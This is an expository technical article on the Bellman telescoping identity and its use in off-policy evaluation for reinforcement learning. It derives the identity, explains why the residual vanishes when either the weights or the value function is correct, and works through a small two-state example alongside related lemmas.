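# The Bellman telescoping identity and its use in off-policy evaluation

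## Evaluating a policy from data that other policies collected

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or rule for making decisions, would perform, using records of decisions that other policies made. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the situations that follow. Many current methods rely on the Bellman telescoping identity. This equation starts with an arbitrary guess of the policy's long-run reward from each situation. It expresses the actual long-run reward as the guess's prediction at the start plus a weighted average of the guess's one-step errors.

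People need such estimates when trying out the policy would be expensive, risky or unethical. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, list robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, add auditing AI agents before deployment, such as an updated driving system that is expensive to road-test but already has logs from its older version.

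*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes HeartSteps, a mobile-health trial in which a phone app could send 44 sedentary adults a suggestion to be active at five decision times a day for 42 days. Whenever a participant was available, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. Liao and colleagues later used these records to estimate how much people would walk under rules that nobody had run, such as sending suggestions only at home or at work. Simply averaging the outcomes of the decisions that matched a rule would miss the later effects of each suggestion, which changes how much the person has walked and how many notifications they have had by later decision times that day. The estimate was higher for the location rule than for sending nothing, but the 95% interval for the difference, −0.016 to 0.402 on a log-step scale, included zero.

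### States, policies and two formulas for the return

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a next state s'. The probabilities of r and s' depend only on s and a. The mean reward for the state-action pair (s,a) is written r(s,a). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The target policy π is the one the analyst wants to evaluate.

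Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t. These multipliers add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying the sum by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average, on the same scale as a single reward. The result is the normalized return:

J(π) = (1−γ) E[r0 + γ r1 + γ² r2 + …]

The expectation is over start states drawn from a fixed distribution, actions drawn from π, and the environment's randomness. Some definitions omit the factor 1−γ, so formulas from different papers can differ by that factor.

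One way to compute J(π) goes through predictions. The value function Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the pair (s,a) onwards when π chooses every later action. Averaging it over the start gives the value form of the return:

J(π) = (1−γ) E[Q^π(s0,a0)]

Here s0 comes from the start distribution and a0 from π. Splitting the sum of rewards into its first term and the rest gives the Bellman equation. Write P^π q for the transition average of a function q of pairs: its value at (s,a) is the expected q at the next pair, with the next state drawn from the environment and the next action from π. Then

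Q^π = r + γ P^π Q^π

In words, the value of a pair is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next pair. Because γ is below 1, Q^π is the only bounded function that satisfies this equation at every pair.

The other way to compute J(π) sorts the rewards by where the agent earned them, instead of when. The discounted occupancy is

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a under π)

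This is the share of discounted time that π spends at the pair, and over all pairs the shares sum to one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, offer a helpful picture of it. Imagine a process that follows π but, after every step, jumps back to a fresh start state with probability 1−γ. The long-run fraction of time this process spends at each pair is d^π. The return is then the mean reward under the occupancy:

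J(π) = E_{d^π}[r]

*Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Uehara, Huang and Jiang, 2020) explains that both formulas give the same number. The analyst needs Q^π only at the start to use the value form, and needs the distribution of visits, but no predictions, to use the occupancy form.

### What the analyst has

The analyst has a fixed set of transitions (s,a,r,s') and cannot collect more. The state-action pairs (s,a) follow some data distribution d^D, and the environment generates each reward r and next state s'. The analyst also has a sample of start states and can compute the action probabilities of the target policy π in any state. The data need not include the next action a', because the analyst can draw it from π at s'.

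The logging policy, the rule that chose the recorded actions, may be unknown, and there may have been several, as when a hospital's records combine the decisions of many doctors. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) addresses this general setting, whereas earlier methods of the same type needed a single, known logging policy. Theoretical work mostly treats the transitions as independent draws for convenience, but Uehara and colleagues point out that one long trajectory also works if its averages converge to those of d^D.

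### Reweighting whole trajectories

Suppose the logging policy is known and the data are whole trajectories of H steps. Importance sampling multiplies the return of each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, leaving a product of H action ratios, one for each step. Each ratio is π(a|s) divided by the logging policy's probability of a in s. The average of the weighted returns is unbiased as long as the logging policy gives some probability to every action the target policy might take. The method does not require a model of the environment, a value function, or the Markov property.

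Importance sampling can have high variance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a process that has one state and two actions. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, and the target policy always chooses the same one. A step has ratio 1/0.5 = 2 if the logged action matches the target's and 0 otherwise, so the weight of an H-step trajectory is 2^H with probability 2^−H and zero otherwise. The weight has mean 1, as it should, but its second moment is (2^H)² × 2^−H = 2^H, which is 1,048,576 at H = 20. At that horizon, only about one trajectory in a million has nonzero weight, so an estimate from 1,000 logged trajectories would be exactly zero about 999 times in 1,000, whatever the rewards.

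*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives such a log for the problem of deciding when to replace an engine. The logging policy again chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy is deterministic. Only one of the twelve four-step trajectories followed the target policy throughout. It received weight 16 and the others received zero, which gave an estimate of 2.97 against a true value of 2.05. The variance of the weight grows quickly with the horizon, from 3 at H = 2 to 1,023 at H = 10.

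A logging policy that picks actions with equal probability disagrees sharply with a deterministic target, but milder disagreement also compounds over time. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the one-step ratios are independent with the same distribution, the second moment of their product is the one-step second moment raised to the power H. Each HeartSteps participant had 210 decision times. For someone available at all of them, the probability that the app's random choices would all match a policy of always sending a suggestion is 0.6^210, less than one in 10^46.

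The data also may not show how large the variance is. In a second simulation, about home visits to families, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* computes the variance of the trajectory weight exactly and finds 7.3 × 10⁴ at H = 32 and 5.8 × 10⁹ at H = 64. An estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at H = 64 than at H = 32, because the trajectories that account for the variance are so rare that none appeared in the sample.

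Liu and colleagues named this growth the curse of horizon. Two standard refinements reduce the variance. Step-wise importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, and weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which adds a little bias but lowers the variance. In general, the variance of both still grows exponentially. Jiang and Li proved that part of this variance is unavoidable if the analyst assumes nothing about the environment. When the state is the entire history, so that no two histories lead to the same state, the variance of every unbiased estimator is at least a sum of terms that contain the squared cumulative ratios. These terms remain as long as the environment keeps adding randomness along the way.

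### Reweighting single pairs

Yet the one-state example is an easy problem. A thousand trajectories of 20 steps contain about 10,000 uses of the target's action, more than enough to learn its average reward. Jiang and Xie explain that the exponentially many action sequences all pass through the same state. Trajectory weights waste data because they don't use this fact.

The occupancy form of the return does. It is a mean over pairs, so the correction can work on pairs as well:

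J(π) = E_D[w*(s,a) r], with w*(s,a) = d^π(s,a) / d^D(s,a)

The subscript D marks an average over the data. The function w* is the occupancy ratio, which many papers call the stationary distribution correction. In the one-state example, w* is 2 on the target's action and 0 on the other action, at every horizon.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with states arranged in a circle. The logging policy steps clockwise with some fixed probability, and the target policy steps counterclockwise with the same probability. Trajectory weights vary enormously because the policies favor opposite directions at every step. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the correct weight for a visit is the ratio for one action. If the fixed probability is 0.9, that ratio is 9 for a counterclockwise step and 1/9 for a clockwise one, however long the process runs. In the home-visit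 simulation, where trajectory weights had a variance of 5.8 billion at 64 steps, the ratio of state visits had a variance of 6.28.

Shorter products do not always lower the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that the ratio for a pair at a given step equals the average cumulative weight of all trajectories that reach the pair at that step. Averaging smooths each term, but the estimate sums the terms over steps, and averaging can also change the covariance between them. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with trajectory weights and 0.32 with the exact pair ratios. Pair ratios have the advantage at long horizons, where the paper gives conditions under which the variance grows exponentially with the horizon for trajectory weights but at most quadratically for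 pair ratios. For problems with finitely many states and a fixed horizon, *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proves a polynomial error bound for an estimator that learns the visit distributions from the data.

The disadvantage of the occupancy ratio is that it must be learned. It depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the analyst does not know, whereas trajectory weights need only the two policies' action probabilities, which the analyst may know. Much of the work built on the telescoping identity consists of ways to estimate the occupancy ratio.

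For the ratio to exist, the data must contain every pair the target policy visits, so d^D must be positive wherever d^π is. This condition is called coverage. Proofs usually also assume that w* is bounded by a finite constant. Covering pairs is a much weaker requirement than covering trajectories, since the data may supply the pairs in any order and from any mixture of policies. Li and colleagues note that if the logging policy never produces a pair, the logs alone cannot identify that pair's contribution to the return, however many trajectories they contain.

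This escape also depends on the state being recorded. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructed a case in which the state is hidden. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. Its first move puts it in one of them, but the analyst cannot see which. The target policy stays in that lane to the end, where the reward depends on the lane. The logging policy, whose choices depend on its own past actions, keeps switching the agent to a lane of its choosing, which erases the result of the first move. Although the logs visit both lanes often, estimating the target policy's return to within 1/8 with 90% confidence takes 43 logged episodes at a horizon of 4 steps and 143,982 at a horizon of 24. Seven episodes collected with the target policy itself would be enough at any horizon.

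### A running example

A process with two states and two actions is small enough to check every later formula by hand. The states are 1 and 2, the actions are a and b, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5. The agent starts in state 1, and the target policy always takes a. Action a leads to either state with probability 1/2, and action b always leads to state 2. The reward is 0 at (1,a) and 1 at the other three state-action pairs. Each of the four pairs makes up a quarter of the data.

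| Pair | Reward | Next state | d^D | d^π | w* | Q^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,a) | 0 | 1 or 2, evenly | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (1,b) | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| (2,a) | 1 | 1 or 2, evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (2,b) | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |

The value form gives J(π) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the occupancy form gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The plain average of the rewards in the data is 0.75, three times the correct value, because half the records come from action b, which the target never takes, and only a quarter come from (1,a), the unrewarded pair where the target spends three quarters of its discounted time. Weighting each reward by w* before averaging gives (3 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1)/4 = 0.25.

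## The identity: derivation, example and why the residual vanishes

An analyst with logged data knows neither Q^π nor d^π. The telescoping identity connects the value form and the occupancy form of the return through a trial function q, which can be any bounded function of state-action pairs, even one that approximates Q^π badly.

The identity rests on a fact about q that involves no rewards:

E_{d^π}[q − γP^π q] = (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)]

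At each state-action pair, we subtract the discounted average of q at the next pair from q at the current pair. The average of these differences over the target policy's visits depends only on the values of q at the start.

### Proof by cancellation

Averaging over d^π means averaging over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, … with weights (1−γ)γ^t. Let q̄_t be the expected value of q at step t when the agent follows π. Since P^π looks one step ahead, the expected value of P^π q at step t is q̄_{t+1}. The left side is therefore

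(1−γ) [(q̄_0 − γq̄_1) + (γq̄_1 − γ²q̄_2) + (γ²q̄_2 − γ³q̄_3) + …]

Every term except the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the sum up to step m reduces to q̄_0 − γ^(m+1) q̄_{m+1}. The second term shrinks to zero as m grows, because q is bounded and γ is below 1. Multiplying by the factor 1−γ in front of the sum gives (1−γ)q̄_0, which is the right side. In deriving DualDICE, Nachum and colleagues could not sample from d^π, so they used this calculation to replace an average over d^π with an average over start states, which they could sample.

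For the running example, we use a deliberately bad guess of q(1,a) = 4 and q(2,a) = 0, instead of the correct values 0.5 and 1.5. The agent starts in state 1, so q̄_0 = 4. Action a then leads to either state with equal probability, so q̄_t = 2 at every later step. With γ = 0.5, the brackets are 4 − 1 = 3, then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, then 0.25, 0.125 and so on. They add up to 4, and multiplying by 1−γ gives 2.

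### Proof from the flow equation

The other proof does not follow the process through time. It starts from an equation for the occupancy itself. Let d0 be the distribution of the first pair, with the state drawn from the start distribution and the action from π. Then

d^π = (1−γ) d0 + γ (P^π)ᵀ d^π

With finitely many pairs, P^π is a matrix with a row for each current pair and a column for each possible next pair. Multiplying it by a column of q values gives the average next value at each pair. Multiplying the transpose (P^π)ᵀ by a distribution of current pairs gives the distribution one step later. Nachum and colleagues describe the equation as conservation of flow. The flow out of a pair must equal the flow into it, either from a fresh start or from earlier pairs. In the running example, the flow into (1,a) is 0.5 from the start plus 0.5 × 0.5 from earlier visits, so its occupancy is 0.75.

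The two matrices satisfy a simple rule. If d is any distribution of pairs, then

Σ d · (P^π q) = Σ ((P^π)ᵀ d) · q

Both sides are the average of q after one step from d. Mathematicians call the operator on the right the adjoint of P^π, a word that also covers problems with infinitely many states, where integrals replace the sums. Applying the rule to d^π moves P^π off the function and onto the occupancy:

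E_{d^π}[q − γP^π q] = Σ (d^π − γ(P^π)ᵀ d^π) · q = (1−γ) Σ d0 · q

The last step is the flow equation. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (Cheng, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this proof in matrix form, and *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives it for general state spaces.

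Conversely, any distribution d that satisfies the reward-free equation for every bounded q must be d^π. When q is 1 at a single state-action pair and 0 elsewhere, the equation becomes the flow equation at that pair. So d satisfies the flow equation at every pair, and d^π is the only distribution that does. An analyst can therefore test a candidate occupancy without observing rewards.

The flow equation determines the occupancy of a pair from the pairs that come before it, much as the Bellman equation determines the value of a pair from the pairs that come after it. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) presents the two side by side as fixed-point equations and calls the one for the ratio w* the adjoint Bellman equation.

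### Adding the reward

The occupancy form of the return is J(π) = E_{d^π}[r]. Adding (1−γ)E[q(s0,a0)] and subtracting the equal quantity E_{d^π}[q − γP^π q] changes nothing, so

J(π) = (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] + E_{d^π}[r + γP^π q − q]

By the Bellman telescoping identity, the return equals the normalized prediction of q at the start plus the expected residual of q averaged over the target policy's visits. The identity is exact for every bounded q.

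Under coverage, reweighting the data by w* gives the same average:

J(π) = (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] + E_D[w*(s,a) (r + γq(s',a') − q(s,a))]

The sampled value q(s',a'), with a' drawn from π, can stand in for P^π q because the weight depends only on (s,a), so the average over next pairs goes through unchanged. Putting an arbitrary weight function w in place of w* gives the evaluation expression:

L(w,q) = (1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] + E_D[w(s,a) (r + γq(s',a') − q(s,a))]

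The identity is then J(π) = L(w*,q). For any w and q, the analyst can estimate both terms of L from the start states and the logged transitions.

The trial function from the running example gives these numbers at the two pairs that the target policy visits:

| Pair | q | γP^π q | Difference q − γP^π q | Reward | Expected residual | d^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,a) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
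| (2,a) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

The mean difference is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2, which matches 0.5 × 4. The mean residual is 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × 2 = −1.75. The identity gives J = 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, which is the correct return, even though the guess at the start was eight times too high.

The calculation from the data gives the same result. If q is set to 0 at both pairs with action b, the expected residuals there are 1. The weights from the first table are 3, 0, 1 and 0, so the weighted mean over the four equally common pairs is (3 × (−3) + 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 1)/4 = −1.75.

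### The difference and the residual

The two middle quantities in that table are easy to confuse. The difference q − γP^π q contains no reward, and its mean under d^π is the normalized start value of q, which is usually not zero. If q = Q^π, the Bellman equation makes the difference equal to the mean reward at every pair (here 0 and 1), so its mean under d^π is J. Uehara and colleagues derived their method for learning weights by substituting Q^π − γP^π Q^π for the reward.

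The full residual is the reward minus the difference. Its mean under d^π is J minus the normalized start value of q. That mean is zero exactly when q gives the correct return from the start, even if q is wrong elsewhere. For example, q(1,a) = 0.5 is correct in state 1, but q(2,a) = 5.5 is far too high in state 2. The expected residuals in the two states are 1 and −3, and their mean is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

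### Two reasons for vanishing

L(w,q) equals J if either w or q is correct. Different parts of the expression vanish in the two cases, as two ways of grouping the same terms show:

L(w,q) = (1−γ)E[q(s0,a0)] + {E_D[w (r + γP^π q − q)]}

L(w,q) = E_D[w r] + {(1−γ)E[q(s0,a0)] − E_D[w (q − γP^π q)]}

If q = Q^π, the Bellman equation implies that the expected residual is zero at every state-action pair. Its weighted average is therefore zero for any bounded w, so the term in braces in the first line vanishes and only the value form of the return remains. This holds even if the weights are negative or nonsensical, and even if the data do not cover the target policy's state-action pairs.

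Now suppose w = w* and q is arbitrary. The expression in braces in the second line is zero by the reward-free equation, so every term containing q cancels, leaving the occupancy form, the weighted mean of the rewards. The residual term in the first line does not have to vanish. In the example it is −1.75, which added to the start value of 2 gives 0.25.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, proved both statements for functions of the state. To build the expression, they added two estimates of the return, the weighted mean reward and the start value, and subtracted a third, which they called a bridge. The bridge is the weighted mean of the reward-free difference. It is a poor estimate on its own because it contains the errors of both w and q, but subtracting it removes whichever of the other two estimates is wrong, provided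 one of them is right.

The running example shows all four combinations. The bad weights are w = 1 everywhere, which is the same as not reweighting. The bad trial function is the one above, with zeros at action b.

| Weights | Trial function | Start value | Weighted mean residual | L(w,q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w* | Q^π | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 everywhere | Q^π | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| w* | bad guess | 2 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
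| 1 everywhere | bad guess | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

In the last row nothing cancels, and the result is worse than the estimate from the bad guess alone.

These results all concern averages over unlimited data. A single sampled residual of Q^π is generally not zero. From (1,a), the residual is 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25 if the process moves to state 1 and 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.25 if it moves to state 2. The same two values occur from (2,a), and in both cases their mean is zero. Squaring the sampled residuals before averaging would give 0.0625 instead of 0, a bias that matters for methods that minimize squared errors.

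When q = Q^π, the choice of weights doesn't change the mean of the estimate, but it does affect the noise. With 1,000 independent transitions, the residual term has a standard error of about 0.006 if every weight is 1 and about 0.013 with the correct weights w*, which multiply the residuals at (1,a) by 3. An analyst who knew Q^π would do best to set w to zero and use the start value.

### The value-error formula

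Several well-known results in reinforcement learning are the same identity with a particular choice of q. Moving the start value to the other side gives the error of a prediction:

(1−γ) E[q(s0,a0)] − J(π) = E_{d^π}[q − r − γP^π q]

The right side is the average Bellman error, the mean residual with its sign reversed. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, stated the formula for episodes with a fixed number of steps. In their version, π is the trial function's greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest q in each state. The sum of q's average Bellman errors over the steps equals the amount by which q overstates that policy's return.

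Earlier results of this kind were mostly inequalities based on the largest error at any state. Jiang and colleagues got an equality by comparing the prediction with the return of q's own greedy policy rather than with the best possible return. In the running example, if ties go to action a, the target policy is greedy for the bad guess, and that guess overstates the return by 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. The mean error is also exactly 1.75, while a bound based on the largest error would be 3.

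Positive and negative errors can offset each other in this average, unlike in the expected squared error that some methods minimize. That suits the formula to OLIVE, the exploration algorithm that the paper introduced. OLIVE keeps a list of candidate value functions, repeatedly picks the one that predicts the highest return from the start, and runs its greedy policy for a few episodes. If the actual return is about as high as predicted, the algorithm stops, since no remaining candidate predicts a higher one. Otherwise, the formula implies that at least one of the H steps has an average Bellman error no smaller than the gap between the prediction and the return, divided by H. OLIVE collects more data at that step and discards every candidate with a large average error there.

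The number of rounds depends on the rank of a table of average Bellman errors. Each step has its own table, with a row for each candidate and a column for each candidate's greedy policy. Each entry is the row candidate's average Bellman error at that step when the column's policy chooses the earlier actions. The paper calls a bound on the rank of these tables the Bellman rank. With exact averages, every round at the same step adds a linearly independent constraint, so the number of rounds at that step cannot exceed the rank. In a process with finitely many states, the rank is at most the number of states, and it can stay small even when the agent sees complex images instead of states.

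### The performance difference lemma

To compare two policies, use one policy's value function as the trial function for the other. The short derivation uses a function v of the state alone. The cancellation is the same as before, so for every bounded v,

J(π) = (1−γ) E[v(s0)] + E_{d^π}[r + γv(s') − v(s)]

Let μ be another policy and V^μ(s) its expected discounted reward from state s. Setting v = V^μ makes the start term J(μ). The expected value of r + γV^μ(s') is Q^μ(s,a), the value of taking action a once and then following μ. This leaves

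J(π) − J(μ) = E_{d^π}[Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the advantage of action a under μ, the gain from taking a now instead of letting μ choose. The lemma expresses the difference in value between two policies as the average advantage of the new policy's actions, computed with the old policy's value function.

Let μ be the policy that always takes b in the running example. It earns 1 at every step, so J(μ) = 1 and V^μ is 2 in both states. Taking a once and then following μ gives Q^μ(1,a) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and Q^μ(2,a) = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The advantages of a in states 1 and 2 are therefore −1 and 0. Their average over the target policy's visits is −0.75, which equals the target policy's value minus μ's, 0.25 − 1.

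*Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first references for the discounted lemma. Cheng and colleagues also cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, and treat the equation for an arbitrary function v as the main result, with the comparison of two policies as a special case.

### The simulation lemma

The trial function can also come from a model of the environment. Suppose the model has rewards r̂ and transition average P̂^π, and let Q̂^π and Ĵ(π) be the value function and return of π inside the model. Q̂^π satisfies the model's Bellman equation, Q̂^π = r̂ + γP̂^π Q̂^π. Its expected residual in the real environment is therefore the mismatch between the two:

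J(π) − Ĵ(π) = E_{d^π}[r − r̂ + γ(P^π − P̂^π) Q̂^π]

A transition error affects the estimate only to the extent that it changes the average next-state value, computed with the model's own values, at pairs the policy visits. Suppose a model of the running example is correct except that action a always leads from state 1 to state 2. In the model, action a is worth 0.8 in state 1 and 1.6 in state 2, so Ĵ = 0.4. The mismatch is 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.6) = −0.2 at (1,a) and zero at (2,a). Its average under the policy's visitation is 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.15, which equals J − Ĵ = 0.25 − 0.4.

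The lemma usually appears as an inequality. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of Kearns and Singh's original 2002 result for rewards between 0 and 1 that are exact in the model. The error in the unnormalized return is at most 2γ/(1−γ)² times the average total variation distance between the model's and the environment's transitions. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of next states. The average is over the policy's visits in the model, which is valid because the identity still holds when the model and the environment swap roles.

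In the example, the bound is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2, while the actual error is 0.3. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves such bounds until their constants cannot be reduced further. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from that result that further gains must come from changing how developers train simulators, since a sharper analysis of the gap would help little.

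The exact form is more useful for comparing policies. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) subtracts the identity for one policy from the identity for another, which shows that the error in the predicted difference between their returns is the difference between their average mismatches. If the mismatch is the same at every pair, it cancels, since both occupancies sum to one. For example, a model that understates every reward by 10 points would still compare policies correctly, even though every return it predicts would be wrong.

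They tested this with 45 policies on each of two simulated control tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. The policies came from three learning algorithms, with three training runs per algorithm and five checkpoints per run. They used a learned model of each task to predict the policies' returns, then compared the predictions with the returns from 50 real episodes per policy. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, so the model ordered about 98% and 90% of the policy pairs correctly.

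Good rankings did not always lead to good choices. On the walker task, the return lost by picking the policy the model ranked highest grew from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalized scale as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32. A larger pool offers more chances to select a policy whose return the model overestimates. Further training inside the fixed model also lowered the policies' real returns on both tasks. The errors cancel when similar policies visit similar pairs, but the identity gives no reason to expect them to cancel for a policy that exploits the model's errors.

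*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to decide when an agent should act on a model's advice. The rule accepts a proposed behavior only if its predicted advantage over a reference behavior exceeds a bound on the model's error for that comparison. The paper also proves that transition accuracy alone cannot determine whether to act on the advice. An arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions. A model can also have the maximum total variation error of 1 and still give every policy its exact value, for example if it predicts the wrong next state but that state has the same future rewards as the right one.

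On three benchmarks that require calling software tools, Llama-3.1-8B completed an average of 91.6% of tasks with the rule, 63.5% without a world model, and 50.8% when it always followed the world model's advice.

### A bound from squaring the trial function

The reward-free equation holds for every bounded function, including q². This gives a stability result that *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) uses to analyze repeated updates. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so (P^π q)² ≤ P^π(q²) at every pair. Averaging over d^π and applying the equation to q² gives

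E_{d^π}[(γP^π q)²] ≤ γ (E_{d^π}[q²] − (1−γ)E[q(s0,a0)²]) ≤ γ E_{d^π}[q²]

When we apply the Bellman update to two guesses, the rewards cancel in their difference. The root-mean-square distance between the guesses, measured over the target policy's visits, therefore shrinks to at most √γ times its previous value. For the bad guess in the running example, the three quantities are 1, 2 and 6.

The same guarantee does not hold under the data distribution. For a function that is 1 at (2,a) and 0 elsewhere, one discounted step reduces the root-mean-square size over the four equally common pairs to 0.79 of the original, which is above the bound of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. With less favorable data the size can grow, which causes problems for methods that repeatedly fit a value function to logged transitions.

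### Conditions, terminal states and other horizons

The cancellation proof works only if the leftover term γ^(m+1) q̄_{m+1} goes to zero as m grows, which it does when the discount γ is below 1 and q is bounded. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) states the performance difference lemma under similar conditions, where bounded rewards keep the value function bounded, and writes out the leftover term in its proof.

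The identity can fail when q is unbounded. Consider a process that counts up from 0 in steps of 1, and let q(n) = γ^(−n). The difference q(n) − γq(n+1) is zero at every state, so its average is zero, but the normalized start value is 1−γ. The leftover term equals 1 at every step, so it never vanishes. Adding q to Q^π gives another solution of the Bellman equation, so the zero-residual test would also fail if unbounded functions were allowed.

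Nachum and colleagues represent the end of an episode as a terminal state that returns to itself forever with reward zero. The identity still holds, but the occupancy now includes the terminal state. Logs usually stop when the episode ends, so they lack the transitions from the terminal state to itself. The simplest remedy is to set q to zero in the terminal state, which makes the residual there zero.

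Leaving q free at the terminal state while omitting the transitions from that state gives a wrong estimate. Suppose an episode consists of one step with reward 1, γ is 0.5, and q is 0 at the start and 2 in the terminal state. The true normalized return is 0.5. The recorded step has residual 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2 and occupancy 0.5, so the estimate is 1. Including the terminal residual, 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 with occupancy 0.5, would add −0.5 and give the correct return.

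If every episode has exactly H steps, the sum is finite and discounting is unnecessary. The trial function may differ from step to step, with q_H set to zero after the last one. Writing J_H for the expected total reward,

J_H(π) = E[q_0(s_0,a_0)] + Σ_{h=0}^{H−1} E[r_h + q_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1}) − q_h(s_h,a_h)]

The expectations are under π, so the analyst needs a separate occupancy ratio for each step to estimate them from the data. Jiang et al. and Zhu et al. both work in this setting.

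The identity also has an undiscounted form for processes that never end, which gives the long-run average reward per step. The start value drops out because its factor, 1−γ, is zero. If d is the long-run distribution of pairs under π, it stays the same from one step to the next, so E_d[q − P^π q] = 0 for every bounded q. The average reward is therefore E_d[r + P^π q − q]. In the running example, the target policy spends half its time in each state in the long run. Without discounting, the bad guess has residuals −2 and 3, and their mean, 0.5, is the correct average reward.

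Both reasons the residual vanishes have undiscounted counterparts, but Tang and colleagues note that the value function needs a different definition, since an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual choice measures rewards relative to their long-run average. With that function as q, the expected value of r + P^π q − q at every state-action pair is the average reward instead of zero, so any weights with mean 1 give the right answer. The condition on the mean must be imposed separately, because a constant q makes q − P^π q zero and so places no constraint on the weights. In the discounted case, the equation holds for a nonzero constant q only if the weights have mean 1.

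### Origins in linear programming

The expression L is older than its use with logged data. Cheng and colleagues trace it to linear programs for Markov decision processes, citing a 1959 report by Manne and a 1968 paper by Denardo and Fox. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. To find the best policy, one can search for the distribution μ of state-action pairs with the highest mean reward, subject to the flow equation, which ensures that some policy could produce μ.

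Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual searches over functions v of the state. It minimizes (1−γ)E[v(s0)] subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] for every state and action, and the solution is the value function of the best policy. The Lagrangian, which joins the two programs, is the objective plus a penalty term for each constraint:

(1−γ) E[v(s0)] + E_μ[r + γv(s') − v(s)]

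If μ(s,a) = w(s,a)d^D(s,a), this is L for a function of the state. In the linear program, an algorithm adjusts the unknowns v and μ, which need not be the value function or occupancy of any policy until the algorithm finishes. A similar program with the policy fixed can be used to evaluate that policy.

More recent papers sometimes give the cancellation argument a later origin. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023), for example, credits it to a 2019 paper by Kostrikov and colleagues. SequenceMatch trains language models to produce text whose occupancy resembles that of a dataset, treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Its derivation uses cancellation to turn an average over the model's own text into a value at the start, then expands that value as an average of v(s) − γv(s') over sequences from any source that follows the same process. This works because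 the start value of a function of states does not depend on the policy. In the running example, if v is 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the mean difference is 2 whether the policy always takes a or always takes b.

Cheng and colleagues used both reasons the residual vanishes in a single proof. Algorithms for the linear program adjust v and μ together, and they wanted to know how far the policy implied by μ falls short of the best one. They compared two values of the Lagrangian. The first combines the algorithm's μ with the exact value function of the policy it implies. The mean residual is then zero in every state, so the Lagrangian equals that policy's return. The second combines the algorithm's v with the occupancy of the best policy. All terms in v then cancel, so the Lagrangian equals the best possible return.

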